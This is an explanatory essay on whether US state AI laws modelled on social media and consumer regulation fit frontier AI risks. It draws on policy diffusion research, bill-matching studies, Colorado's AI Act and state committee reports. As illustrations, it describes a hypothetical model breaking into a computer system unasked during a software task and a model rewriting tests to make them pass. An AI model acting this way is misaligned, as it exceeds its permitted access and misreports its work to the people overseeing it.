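# Do state AI laws modelled on social media regulation fit frontier AI risks?

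## How policies spread between states, and what counts as a frontier risk

State legislatures write much of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States. Some of their statutes cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. Others cover companion chatbots, which are programs that simulate a friend or partner, and a handful cover the firms that train the most capable AI models. Legislators usually borrow from other states and from older law on elections, crime, privacy, consumer protection and social media. Do laws borrowed this way, especially those modelled on social media regulation, fit the most severe risks of AI?

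Suppose a campaign consultant fakes a video of a rival candidate confessing to bribery and posts it a week before the vote. The harm depends on people watching it, and a legislature has familiar tools for that, such as requiring a label, making the platform remove the video, or letting the candidate sue. Now suppose a company gives an AI model a routine software job, and the model gets around an obstacle by breaking into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. Labels and removal orders would not help, because there is no video and no audience. A law that helped would probably have to apply to the firm that trained the model, months before the break-in. Incidents in 2026 made this kind of break-in less hypothetical.

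How well a law written for the video works for the break-in depends partly on what legislators borrow from it. Political scientists have studied such borrowing since the 1960s. They call it policy diffusion, the process by which some governments' earlier choices influence another government's policy choice.

### Leaders and followers

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, gathered the adoption dates of 88 programmes, from highway departments to arts councils, and gave each state a score for speed. For each programme he took the years between the first and last adoption and worked out what fraction had gone by when a given state acted. A state that acted ten years into a twenty-year spread got 0.5. One minus the state's average fraction was its score. New York came top with 0.656 and Mississippi last with 0.298, and larger, richer, more industrial states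 generally did better. (Mississippi was also the first state to adopt a general sales tax, so the score describes a tendency and no more.)

Walker's explanation was that officials lack the time to search for the best possible policy, so they look for another state that seems to have solved a similar problem and reason by analogy. A sponsor has a much easier job if a neighbouring state has adopted the policy without the predicted disaster. Once enough states have a programme, it becomes something a respectable state ought to have, and holding out gets awkward. Walker quotes a New Jersey governor of the 1940s who wanted more time to study a law against job discrimination but felt he could not wait, because New York had already passed one.

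Analogies can also mislead. Walker mentions an old complaint among students of local government that dry, thinly settled western states had copied forms of government from the crowded East that did not suit the Great Plains. The worry about AI law is similarly that states are copying rules from social media regulation that do not suit frontier AI risks.

Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, put the idea of contact between states into an equation and tried it on twelve laws in education, welfare and civil rights. Let *A* be the share of states that have a law in a given year, and *L* the largest share that will ever adopt it. Then

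*A*(next year) − *A*(this year) = *b* × *A* × (*L* − *A*)

New adoptions depend on meetings between states that have the law and states that might still adopt it, and *b* measures how often a meeting produces an adoption. The total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly at first because there are few adopters to meet, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once few candidates remain.

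The equation fitted all twelve laws closely, but so did a simpler one with no contact term. Adding contact made a statistically significant improvement for only six laws, none of them a civil rights law. Gray pointed out that an S-curve does not prove influence, because one also appears when many small, unrelated causes determine when each state adopts a law. She also doubted that "innovativeness" was a single trait. States that led on one civil rights law tended to lead on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlation among education laws was only 0.17.

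### One state, one year

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, changed the question. Instead of ranking states, they estimated the chance that a particular state would adopt a lottery in a particular year, given that it had not done so already:

*h*(*i*, *t*) = Pr(state *i* adopts in year *t*, given no adoption before *t*)

Each state contributes one observation per year until it adopts a lottery. From 1964 to 1986, only about 3% of these state-years ended in an adoption. A state's estimated chance of adopting depended on internal conditions, such as its budget, election calendar, income and the strength of religious opposition to gambling, and on how many of its neighbours already had a lottery.

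Neighbouring states' lotteries made adoption more likely, but the size of the effect depended heavily on a state's finances and election timing. In an otherwise average state with poor finances and an election for governor that year, the predicted chance of adoption rose from 2.1% when no neighbours had a lottery to 30% when six did. With moderate finances, in the year after an election, it rose from 0.1% to 6.5%. So neighbours seem to influence mainly states that already have their own reasons to act.

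The method became standard, but Boehmke and Skinner (2012) observed that most studies now look at one policy at a time and lose sight of the general differences between states that interested Walker. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, tested how far the findings generalise. They tried to predict which of 170 policies that began in the states would become national, using the type of policy, its period, and traits of the early adopters such as wealth and ideology. Their model was right about 57% of the time, while guessing "no" for every policy would have been right 52% of the time. The factors that explain why a state adopts a law are therefore of little use in predicting whether it will become national, and early adoption in California does not mean that a bill is on its way to Congress.

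### Why similar laws do not prove copying

Suppose three neighbouring states, Northland, Midland and Southland, each pass a law this spring that requires a label on AI-made campaign videos. Northland passed its law after a fake recording of the governor caused an uproar. Midland passed its law after an uproar over a different fake, and its drafters started from the state's old statute on false campaign leaflets. Southland had no incident, but a senator there read about Northland's law and had staff adapt it.

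Northland, Midland and Southland are neighbours that passed laws on the same subject in the same season, so a map would not show that only Southland copied Northland. If Northland had never acted, Midland would still have its law, but Southland probably would not.

Berry and Berry warned that neighbouring states often resemble each other, so they may adopt policies at similar times for similar internal reasons. They proposed estimating the effects of internal conditions and of neighbours in the same equation. If the neighbour effect is an illusion, it should then shrink to almost nothing. This helps only to the extent that the researcher has thought of the right internal conditions and can measure them. Gilardi (2016) similarly distinguishes diffusion from convergence, which means policies becoming more alike for any reason.

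In Gray's data, eighteen states adopted aid to mothers with dependent children in 1913 alone. Some of them surely watched each other, but a good part of the rush looks like the effect of the same national politics on many states at once. A White House conference had promoted the idea in 1909, and the Progressive movement was at its height. In the last elections for governor before 1913, the Progressive Party averaged 15.2% of the vote in the states that adopted that year and 6.5% in those that waited.

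The same caution applies to the claim that states copy a social media template. A template here is any law, bill or model bill whose wording or structure others reuse. If a chatbot law and a social media law both require age checks, one may have copied the other, or both may have drawn on much older rules about selling to children.

### Learning, competition, emulation, coercion

When one government does influence another, it can do so in several ways, which have very different implications for whether the copied law is any good. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) separated four of them by studying three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes.

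Learning means officials look at how a policy turned out elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. Shipan and Volden could not observe success directly, so as a proxy they used the share of a state's population that already lived under a similar local rule. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 49% higher odds of adoption.

Competition means that officials worry about what they will lose to neighbours; a restaurant ban, for example, may send diners to the next town. A one-standard-deviation increase in the population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own population, was associated with a 33% drop in the odds that the city would adopt it.

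Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means adopting a policy because another government has it, without first judging whether it worked there. A government that makes that judgment first is learning instead. A city was three times as likely to adopt the rule in any given year if the nearest bigger city already had it.

Coercion comes from higher levels of government. A state law on the same subject was associated with 26% lower odds of a local law. A preemption clause, which makes a higher government's law override a lower one's, cut those odds by 94%.

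Those figures come from testing each mechanism separately. With all four in one model, the estimate for emulation fell to less than half its size, mostly because a good deal of the apparent emulation was learning from other cities in the state. The remaining effect had roughly halved again two years after the bigger city acted. The effects of learning and competition faded more slowly. Larger cities learned more and emulated less. The effect of preemption barely changed regardless of what else the model included.

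Competition presumably carries over to states and AI, since a governor can fear losing AI firms much as a mayor fears losing diners. Coercion carries over less directly. States have sovereignty of their own under the Constitution and cities don't, so we shouldn't expect a federal statute to produce the same 94%. The threat of preemption can even speed up adoption. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules before a preemption law took effect. Localities passed 89 rules in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before.

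Learning is the hard mechanism to identify. Shipan and Volden measure opportunities to learn, and they defend this measure on the ground that antismoking rules worked and cities seldom repealed them. Where evidence of success is thin, they say, it is harder to know what anyone is learning. Most AI statutes are too young to have much of a record. A legislature that copies a law passed last year can find out who lobbied against it and whether anyone sued, but it can hardly find out whether the law prevented harm, especially when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Much of the copying could therefore be emulation rather than learning.

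Party control, as well as size and geography, can influence which states a state emulates. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of Republican-controlled states, which may copy voter identification laws and abortion bans from one another. It also stresses the role of people who spread policies, including officials, activists and business figures with contacts in several states.

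### Text, structure and frame

Before a legislature can adopt a policy, someone has to define the problem. A frame is a definition of the problem that settles what the harm is, who causes it and what kind of remedy fits. For example, smoking in bars can be framed as a question of staff safety, personal freedom or whether bars will go out of business, and each frame leads to a different argument about the law.

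In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018) looked for the effects of diffusion at this early stage. They collected 52,675 paragraphs about smoking restrictions from newspapers in 49 states between 1996 and 2013, and used a statistical model to sort the content into twelve topics. Then they checked whether each topic became more or less prominent in a state as more of the states it usually follows adopted bans.

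Experience elsewhere changed the debate on practical topics, even before the state had passed anything. People talked less about bars and restaurants, which fits the fact that the predicted ruin did not happen. They talked more about enforcement and about casinos, which did tend to lose money. The two moral topics, freedom and health, were discussed about as much as before, although Gilardi and colleagues had expected them to fade as people came to take them for granted.

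The study finds an association between laws in some states and talk in others, but does not establish cause. It also does not test whether one state's talk shapes another's, so it is not evidence that a frame can spread directly from state to state, though that is plausible. Still, if AI resembles smoking here, legislators will be slower to revise the moral premise they started from than their views on whether labels work or whether firms leave.

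For AI, the most relevant frame is content harm, which places the danger in what people see or hear, such as a fake video or a harmful chat. A state can adopt that frame without copying anyone's wording. Copying happens at three levels, and each requires different evidence.

Walker reports that twenty states copied California's 1931 fair trade law word for word or nearly so, and that ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors, which they would not have done if they had drafted their laws independently. After the errors were discovered, seventeen states switched to copying Arkansas's version, which was based on a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists, so a template can come from outside government.

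**Legal structure.** A state can copy a law's duties, triggers and penalties but reword the text. It can also change parts of the law, which the literature calls reinvention. Some changes leave very little of the original policy. Walker notes that Oklahoma followed other states in setting up a civil rights commission but gave it $2,500 to operate on.

Two state laws can share a frame, or view of the problem, even when their wording and mechanisms differ completely. For example, one state might jail people who make deepfakes while another requires platforms to label them, but both laws locate the harm in what the viewer sees.

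Text-matching software will catch copied passages but may miss ideas borrowed without the wording, so every state could frame AI the same way even if the software found few copied bills. Shared text also doesn't necessarily show that bills were modelled on social media law. Two AI bills may share a long passage because both copied it from an old consumer protection statute.

### Dangerous capability and misalignment

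Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them. These models can lead to severe harm.

Frontier risk here means severe harm from either a model's dangerous capabilities or its misalignment. A dangerous capability is the ability to give serious help with mass harm, for example by guiding an amateur through producing a lethal virus. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend, for example by rewriting software tests when told to make the software pass them.

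A model can have dangerous capabilities without being misaligned, and the reverse. If a model has a dangerous capability, a customer can misuse it even when the model is perfectly obedient. A badly misaligned model is mostly a nuisance if it can't do much. The break-in described at the start involved both, because getting into the system took skill and doing so unasked was misalignment.

The definition of frontier risk includes severity, so it excludes most misbehaviour by AI models. It also excludes some grave harms, such as a teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot, because it sorts harms by cause and scale, not by whose suffering counts. A convincing fake of a political candidate may come from a small, cheap model that no computing threshold would cover.

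Some frontier risks fit the content-harm frame. Instructions for making a virus are content that someone reads, so a law about harmful output could in principle cover them. Misalignment falls outside the frame because a model can do damage through actions that no member of the public ever sees.

### Five features of a law

The families of AI law differ so much that comparing their titles or stated aims isn't useful, but five features allow a fair comparison. A state that copies another's legal structure copies most of these features, whatever wording it uses. Both laws in the table are invented, one for each of the opening cases.

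| Feature | A law on campaign videos | A law on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The video's maker, and perhaps the platform | The firm that trains the model |
| What event triggers it | Publication close to an election | Training above a computing threshold, or a serious incident |
| Whether it acts before or after harm | Partly before (a label), mostly after | Mostly before, with reports afterwards |
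| What information it produces | A notice to viewers | Test results and incident reports for a state agency |
| What it can order | Removal, damages, a fine | A fine; in a stronger version, a delay to release |

A law can place duties on the developer, which trains the model, the deployer, which offers it in a product, or the platform, which hosts what users post. One company can be all three. But if a model breaks into a computer system during the developer's own testing, there may be no deployer or platform yet, and duties that fall only on them would apply to nobody.

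The events that trigger legal duties cause a similar problem. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale does not cover the months before, when the firm may already be using a new model internally. A penalty imposed after harm occurs can still make firms careful in advance, but it is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage is more than the company could ever pay.

Information from developers matters more for frontier risk than for videos, because anyone can watch a video, while the only record of a break-in by a model may be in the developer's own logs. But a statute can require a developer to disclose an alarming test result without giving any official the authority to delay the release. The report's value then depends on who reads it and what other powers they have.

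## How much of state AI legislation is copied

Shared wording is the easiest kind of borrowing to measure, because a computer can check thousands of bills for it. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills and found that very few closely matched any of them. Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released the results in January 2026. The three model bills have little to do with deepfakes, companion chatbots or frontier models, so the finding covers only part of the question.

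### What the bills are about

The researchers took bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 from Open States, a public database. Each bill contained at least one term from a long list that included "deep fake", "facial recognition" and "frontier model". To exclude passing mentions, the researchers also required the phrase "artificial intelligence", a reference to automated decisions, or enough of the other terms. They left out about 89 budget bills and everything from Puerto Rico's legislature, whose bills are generally in Spanish. That left 240 federal bills and 1,564 state bills. New York had the most (176), well ahead of Massachusetts (119) and California (112). The filter still let in at least one irrelevant measure, a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning a state agricultural forum.

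The researchers then sorted the bills using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "sexual, child, image, offense". The model produced twelve topics and gave each bill a probability of belonging to each one. A bill counted towards a topic if that probability was at least 25%. The researchers merged the twelve topics by hand into seven clusters.

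| Cluster | Bills | States with at least one (including Washington, D.C.) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 51 |
| AI task forces | 531 | 47 |
| Education | 335 | 41 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 37 |
| Health | 189 | 33 |
| Law enforcement | 144 | 32 |
| Social media safety | 106 | 24 |

The column adds up to more than 1,804 because a bill could belong to several clusters.

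Social media safety is the smallest cluster, but social media law may have had more influence than that suggests. The sample included ordinary social media bills only if they mentioned AI. The model also sorts bills by vocabulary, so a deepfake bill that copied its removal duty from a social media law could still be placed in the synthetic content cluster because it uses words like "candidate" and "audio". A Minnesota bill to keep minors away from recreational chatbots was placed in the social media cluster, which suggests that chatbot bills use similar language to social media bills but is weak evidence of copying.

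No cluster of frontier AI bills appeared, even though "frontier model" was a search term. A Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems fell under consumer protection, along with bills on hiring software. There were probably too few frontier bills to form their own cluster, and the sample ends some months before California enacted its frontier law.

Many state AI bills would not regulate anything. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and found 3,124 that were clearly about AI. A language model classified each one, and people checked its work. It labelled 61.7% as regulatory, while one in four was purely procedural, such as a bill to create a task force or require a study or report. A raw count of AI bills therefore overstates how much AI law states are trying to make, and when one state copies another's bill to create a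 task force, the copying has few consequences.

### Ten matching sentences

Pham and colleagues compared every bill with three templates from outside government. Workday, a maker of human resources software, reportedly wrote one, and the news outlet The Record obtained a copy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators and businesses, finished its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

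The software split each text into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by how much editing would turn one into the other. In simplified form the score is

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of both texts)

If a legislator replaces 20 characters in a 100-character sentence from the model bill, changing one version into the other takes 20 deletions and 20 insertions. The two versions have 200 characters in total, so their similarity is 1 − 40/200, or 80%, which is exactly the cut-off. The software also lets a short sentence match part of a longer one. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model bill's sentences reached 80%.

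| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Even if no bill matched two templates, that makes 25 bills out of 1,804, or 1.4%.

The total depends on the ten-sentence threshold, since a bill with nine copied sentences counts the same as a bill with none. The Record had named six state bills that resembled Workday's text. One of them, Connecticut's SB 2, fell short of the threshold, while an Oklahoma bill it had not named met it. The researchers also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their search terms, which could have removed some copied sentences.

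The closest match was in Congress, where the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but drops the part on data security. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* that the act was openly based on that text. Workday's text appeared only in state bills, and ALEC's only in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah.

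A match doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, yet four bills from that year match it. The study used each bill's latest version, so some may have gained the wording later, but others may have been a source for the model. Pham and colleagues raise the same possibility about Workday's model, whose text became public only in March 2024. They also suggest that bad press may explain why Workday matches fell from five to one. That is possible, but the numbers are tiny and the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months.

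The larger gap is that the three templates deal with automated decisions, civil rights and general AI policy, so comparing bills with them could not have revealed copying among deepfake or frontier bills. The researchers did not compare the 542 synthetic-content bills with one another, and they list that as a question for later work. These figures therefore do not rule out that half of the 542 derive from a single state's statute.

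### Copying between states

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that copying across state lines was rare and mostly involved definitions. Repetition within a state was common, which is unsurprising because legislators often reintroduce failed bills or file the same bill in both chambers. A simple count of similar bills would therefore overstate how much states copy from one another. The paper's summary gives no figure for cross-state copying, so it can't establish how original any one family of laws is.

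A copied definition can limit who a law covers, even if the rest of the law is original. For example, if a state copied from another state a definition of "developer" that covered only firms selling software for hiring decisions, and then wrote its own strict safety duties, those duties would not apply to a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it internally.

Even if states rarely copy each other's bills, legislators may still borrow wording from elsewhere. An article published by LSE (2015) reported that, on the two issues studied, state legislators tended to take their wording from interest groups' model bills rather than from other states.

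### Small staffs copy more

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested a version of Walker's idea that officials borrow because they are short of time, using nearly 400 bills on twelve policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They measured copying with cosine similarity, a standard tool for detecting plagiarism. If *A* and *B* list how often each word occurs in two bills, then

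similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖)

The score is 1 if the bills use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Unlike sentence matching, it ignores word order, so two bills on one subject will score above zero even if nobody copied. For each new law, the researchers took its highest score against any earlier state's law and put it on a scale of 0 to 100. Indiana's 2000 safe haven law, which covers parents who give up a newborn, scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana copied passages directly but lowered the age limit and added protection for the parent's identity.

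Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. The model predicted that a law from New Hampshire, at the bottom of the professionalism index, would score about 21 points higher than one from California, at the top. With a different index, the gap was 14 points. When Hansen and colleagues separated the three components, only staff spending was still associated with copying, and each extra $100,000 per legislator went with a score 3.9 points lower. A more conservative statistical model gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant, so small staffs are a likely but unproven cause of copying. The researchers also acknowledge that the twelve policies were not a random sample.

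Copying can do practical damage. A governor of Missouri vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa later studied organ donor registration and said in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) that copying was associated with "about a 12% reduction in success". He added that a state gets most of the benefit just from having the policy. That is less reassuring for AI, because most of the original laws are still unproven.

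### Which states adopt AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applied the year-by-year method of Berry and Berry to early AI laws. State legislatures considered 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and enacted 27. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that legislators feared voters would see AI as a threat to jobs. There was weak evidence that states were more likely to adopt when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Adoption by a neighbouring state made no significant difference.

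The unemployment result is more persuasive than the inflation result. The study used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that happened in 2021 and 2022. The lack of a neighbour effect is also weak evidence against diffusion. There were only 27 laws, and they included measures such as a Utah programme to bring universities and companies together on AI. A legislator could easily ignore a neighbouring state's research partnership and still copy its deepfake law.

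Party mattered more in individual votes, where Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills to protect consumers. Votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear party pattern.

Chatbots and deepfakes were much bigger political issues by 2025. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills that year. By October, legislatures had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6%), compared with 15.5% of the bills on transparency and trust. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills mostly set up institutions and offended few people. Bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states, possibly because they were more ambitious. If so, the laws that pass and become templates are not representative of what legislators wanted to do.

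### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 became a template, though it was not obviously based on social media law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies had to assess their systems' impact, run risk-management programmes and take steps against algorithmic discrimination, which means automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex.

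The people behind the law had worked on privacy legislation. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a prime sponsor, was working on Colorado's privacy act when he began talking with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who was writing a privacy bill. IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* traces a multistate working group on AI to these conversations. Many of the group's members had no background in technology, so existing bills were useful to them as templates. By late 2024, the group had more than 200 legislators from 47 states, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024).

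Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported in February 2024 that Maroney had prepared a Connecticut bill, SB 2, with help from the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Colorado passed its law that May. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2025) lists Colorado's Rodriguez as a member of the group's steering committee. The group is therefore a likely channel between the two states, although sitting on the same committee doesn't prove that its members drafted Colorado's text together.

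Other members tried to pass similar laws, mostly without success. Connecticut's Senate approved SB 2 in 2024, but the House never took it up because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney tried again in 2025, but that April Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reported that Lamont still opposed the bill and that the working group was "on pause". Virginia's legislature passed a bill by Michelle Maldonado, another committee member, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Giovanni Capriglione's bill in Texas became law in 2025 after he removed most of the duties that resembled Colorado's. Georgia legislators introduced a bill that would require companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems.

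Colorado's law never took effect, so none of these legislators could learn from its results, though they could see the political trouble it caused. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before its February 2026 start date. A bill to narrow it failed in the regular session of 2025, and legislators in a special session that year agreed only to delay it to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In the spring of 2026 the AI company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined on its side, and a federal court paused enforcement.

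Rodriguez introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act is much narrower and drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone the decision goes against can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision. The new act therefore removes most of what the old law required before any harm occurred, and much of what remains applies after a bad decision.

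The replacement's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the same day. The start date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the law on 20 November in *A view from DC*. At an October hearing on the draft rules, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

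The new act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), draws on existing consumer law. It takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from an earlier part of the state's consumer code, and the attorney general enforces it as consumer protection law. A lender can meet some of its duties under the act with notices that federal credit law already requires. The act's definition of an important decision expressly excludes content moderation, search and advertising.

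Being based on earlier legislation doesn't help the act address frontier risk. The act applies to technology that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual, so it would not cover a model that breaks into a computer system while doing a software task. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or sets them up for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A company that builds a system only for internal use does not count as a "developer" unless it lets someone else use the system for such decisions.

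## How state officials describe AI risk

Comparing legal texts can show that Colorado took a definition from its consumer code, but not what legislators thought the danger was before drafting began, when they may already have decided how to frame it. Committee reports are a better source for that. At least 31 states have set up a committee, task force or working group to study AI. Eighteen of those bodies had published a report when Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the risks officials described with those researchers write about.

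### What eighteen committees worried about

The researchers classified risks using the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They marked every explicit mention of a risk in the committee reports and assigned it to one or more of these categories. They counted a warning that personal data might leak, but not a statement that data privacy is important. They gave a brief mention the same weight as a whole chapter.

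| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% (none) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% (3 reports) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% (2) |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% (8) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% (9) |
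| Toxic content | 33% | 27% (5) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% (9) |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% (9) |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but its table gives 16%. The table must be right, because two of 18 reports would be 11% and three would be just under 17%.

No committee raised the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, the core of misalignment. If committees had raised it as often as the literature does, eight or nine would have. Three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with about ten expected on the same basis. The researchers used a lenient cut-off for statistical significance, but these two gaps are large enough to pass a stricter one. Two reports mentioned dangerous capabilities, compared with an expected four or five, but that difference doesn't mean much in a sample this small.

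Misinformation as a whole appeared in 44% of committee reports and 46% of research documents, so the committees did not focus on false content more than researchers do. They raised two other concerns far more often than researchers did: that AI works worse for some groups of people, and that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. Those are concerns of discrimination and consumer law, and they lead more naturally to something like Colorado's 2024 act than to a copy of a social media statute. Illinois compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, Massachusetts compared it to the space race, and some other committees compared it to the internet. The closest example of a social media frame is probably in South Dakota, where one committee had to study both AI and minors' access to the internet.

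The committees' purposes partly explain their silence on frontier risk. Eleven of the 18 wanted to promote economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services with AI. Someone assessing whether a chatbot can answer questions about public benefits has no particular reason to bring up engineered viruses. The committees also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they mentioned no risks for agriculture. Their choice of witnesses may have contributed too. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants: 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

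The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The Repository's documents were included because they catalogue risks, so they list more of them than a report that also has to cover workforce training. That would explain lower figures for every risk, but not why the figure for misinformation stayed level while misalignment disappeared.

Most of the reports also predate the incidents of 2026. Vermont's dates from 2020 and most of the others from 2023 to 2025. The search stopped at the first committee found in each state, so California appears only through a 2023 report on generative AI, although Governor Gavin Newsom later convened a separate group on frontier models. That group published its final report in June 2025, according to the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills. Including that report might well have raised the count from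 zero to one.

How often researchers mention a risk is a poor measure of how bad it is. For a better measure, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge the same 24 categories. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers (the Delphi method). Assuming no new safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad for society, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

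These are averages of opinion, and they look high. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period, though with a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The ranking is more useful than the numbers. False information was still among the five most severe risks, with almost the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks (3.44 and 3.49 out of 5). The committees therefore had good reason to discuss misinformation, but they showed less interest in the risks that the experts thought most likely to end in catastrophe.

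### Attaching AI to an easier subject

A committee report is only advisory, but a bill's sponsor decides whether it is a policing, privacy or children's bill, and that choice can settle early how the risk is framed.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) call this choice "subsystem shopping" in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. A policy subsystem is the set of committees, lobbyists, accepted definitions of the problem and favoured remedies that develops around an area such as insurance or policing. AI was too new to have its own subsystem, so a sponsor could pursue a goal in whichever existing area had the easiest politics. They traced this in four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

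In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the bias was theoretical and that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The sponsor, a Republican named Greg Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. He dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias, kept the requirement that they be open to public inspection, and won a unanimous vote. A witness from the ACLU helped by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which made the bill look less like criminal justice reform and more like a check on government software. The trade association for bail insurers, who lose business when defendants are released without paying bail, was another influential supporter.

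In 2021, a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing became a familiar fight between insurers and civil rights groups and passed on party lines. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though its rules were stricter. Its sponsors had covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming purely a policing bill. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and two witnesses opposed it.

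A choice like this can lead legislators to see AI the way they saw social media. Suppose a senator is uneasy about AI in general but can't get a general bill heard. A bill about AI and children can go to the committee that handled social media and age checks last year, where the same advocates testify and the staff still have last year's text on file. Everyone there already thinks of harm as something a child sees on a screen, and expects to address it with age checks, parental controls and warnings. They apply this view to AI without anyone having to argue that it resembles social media, and they never discuss risks such as a model breaking into a computer system during testing.

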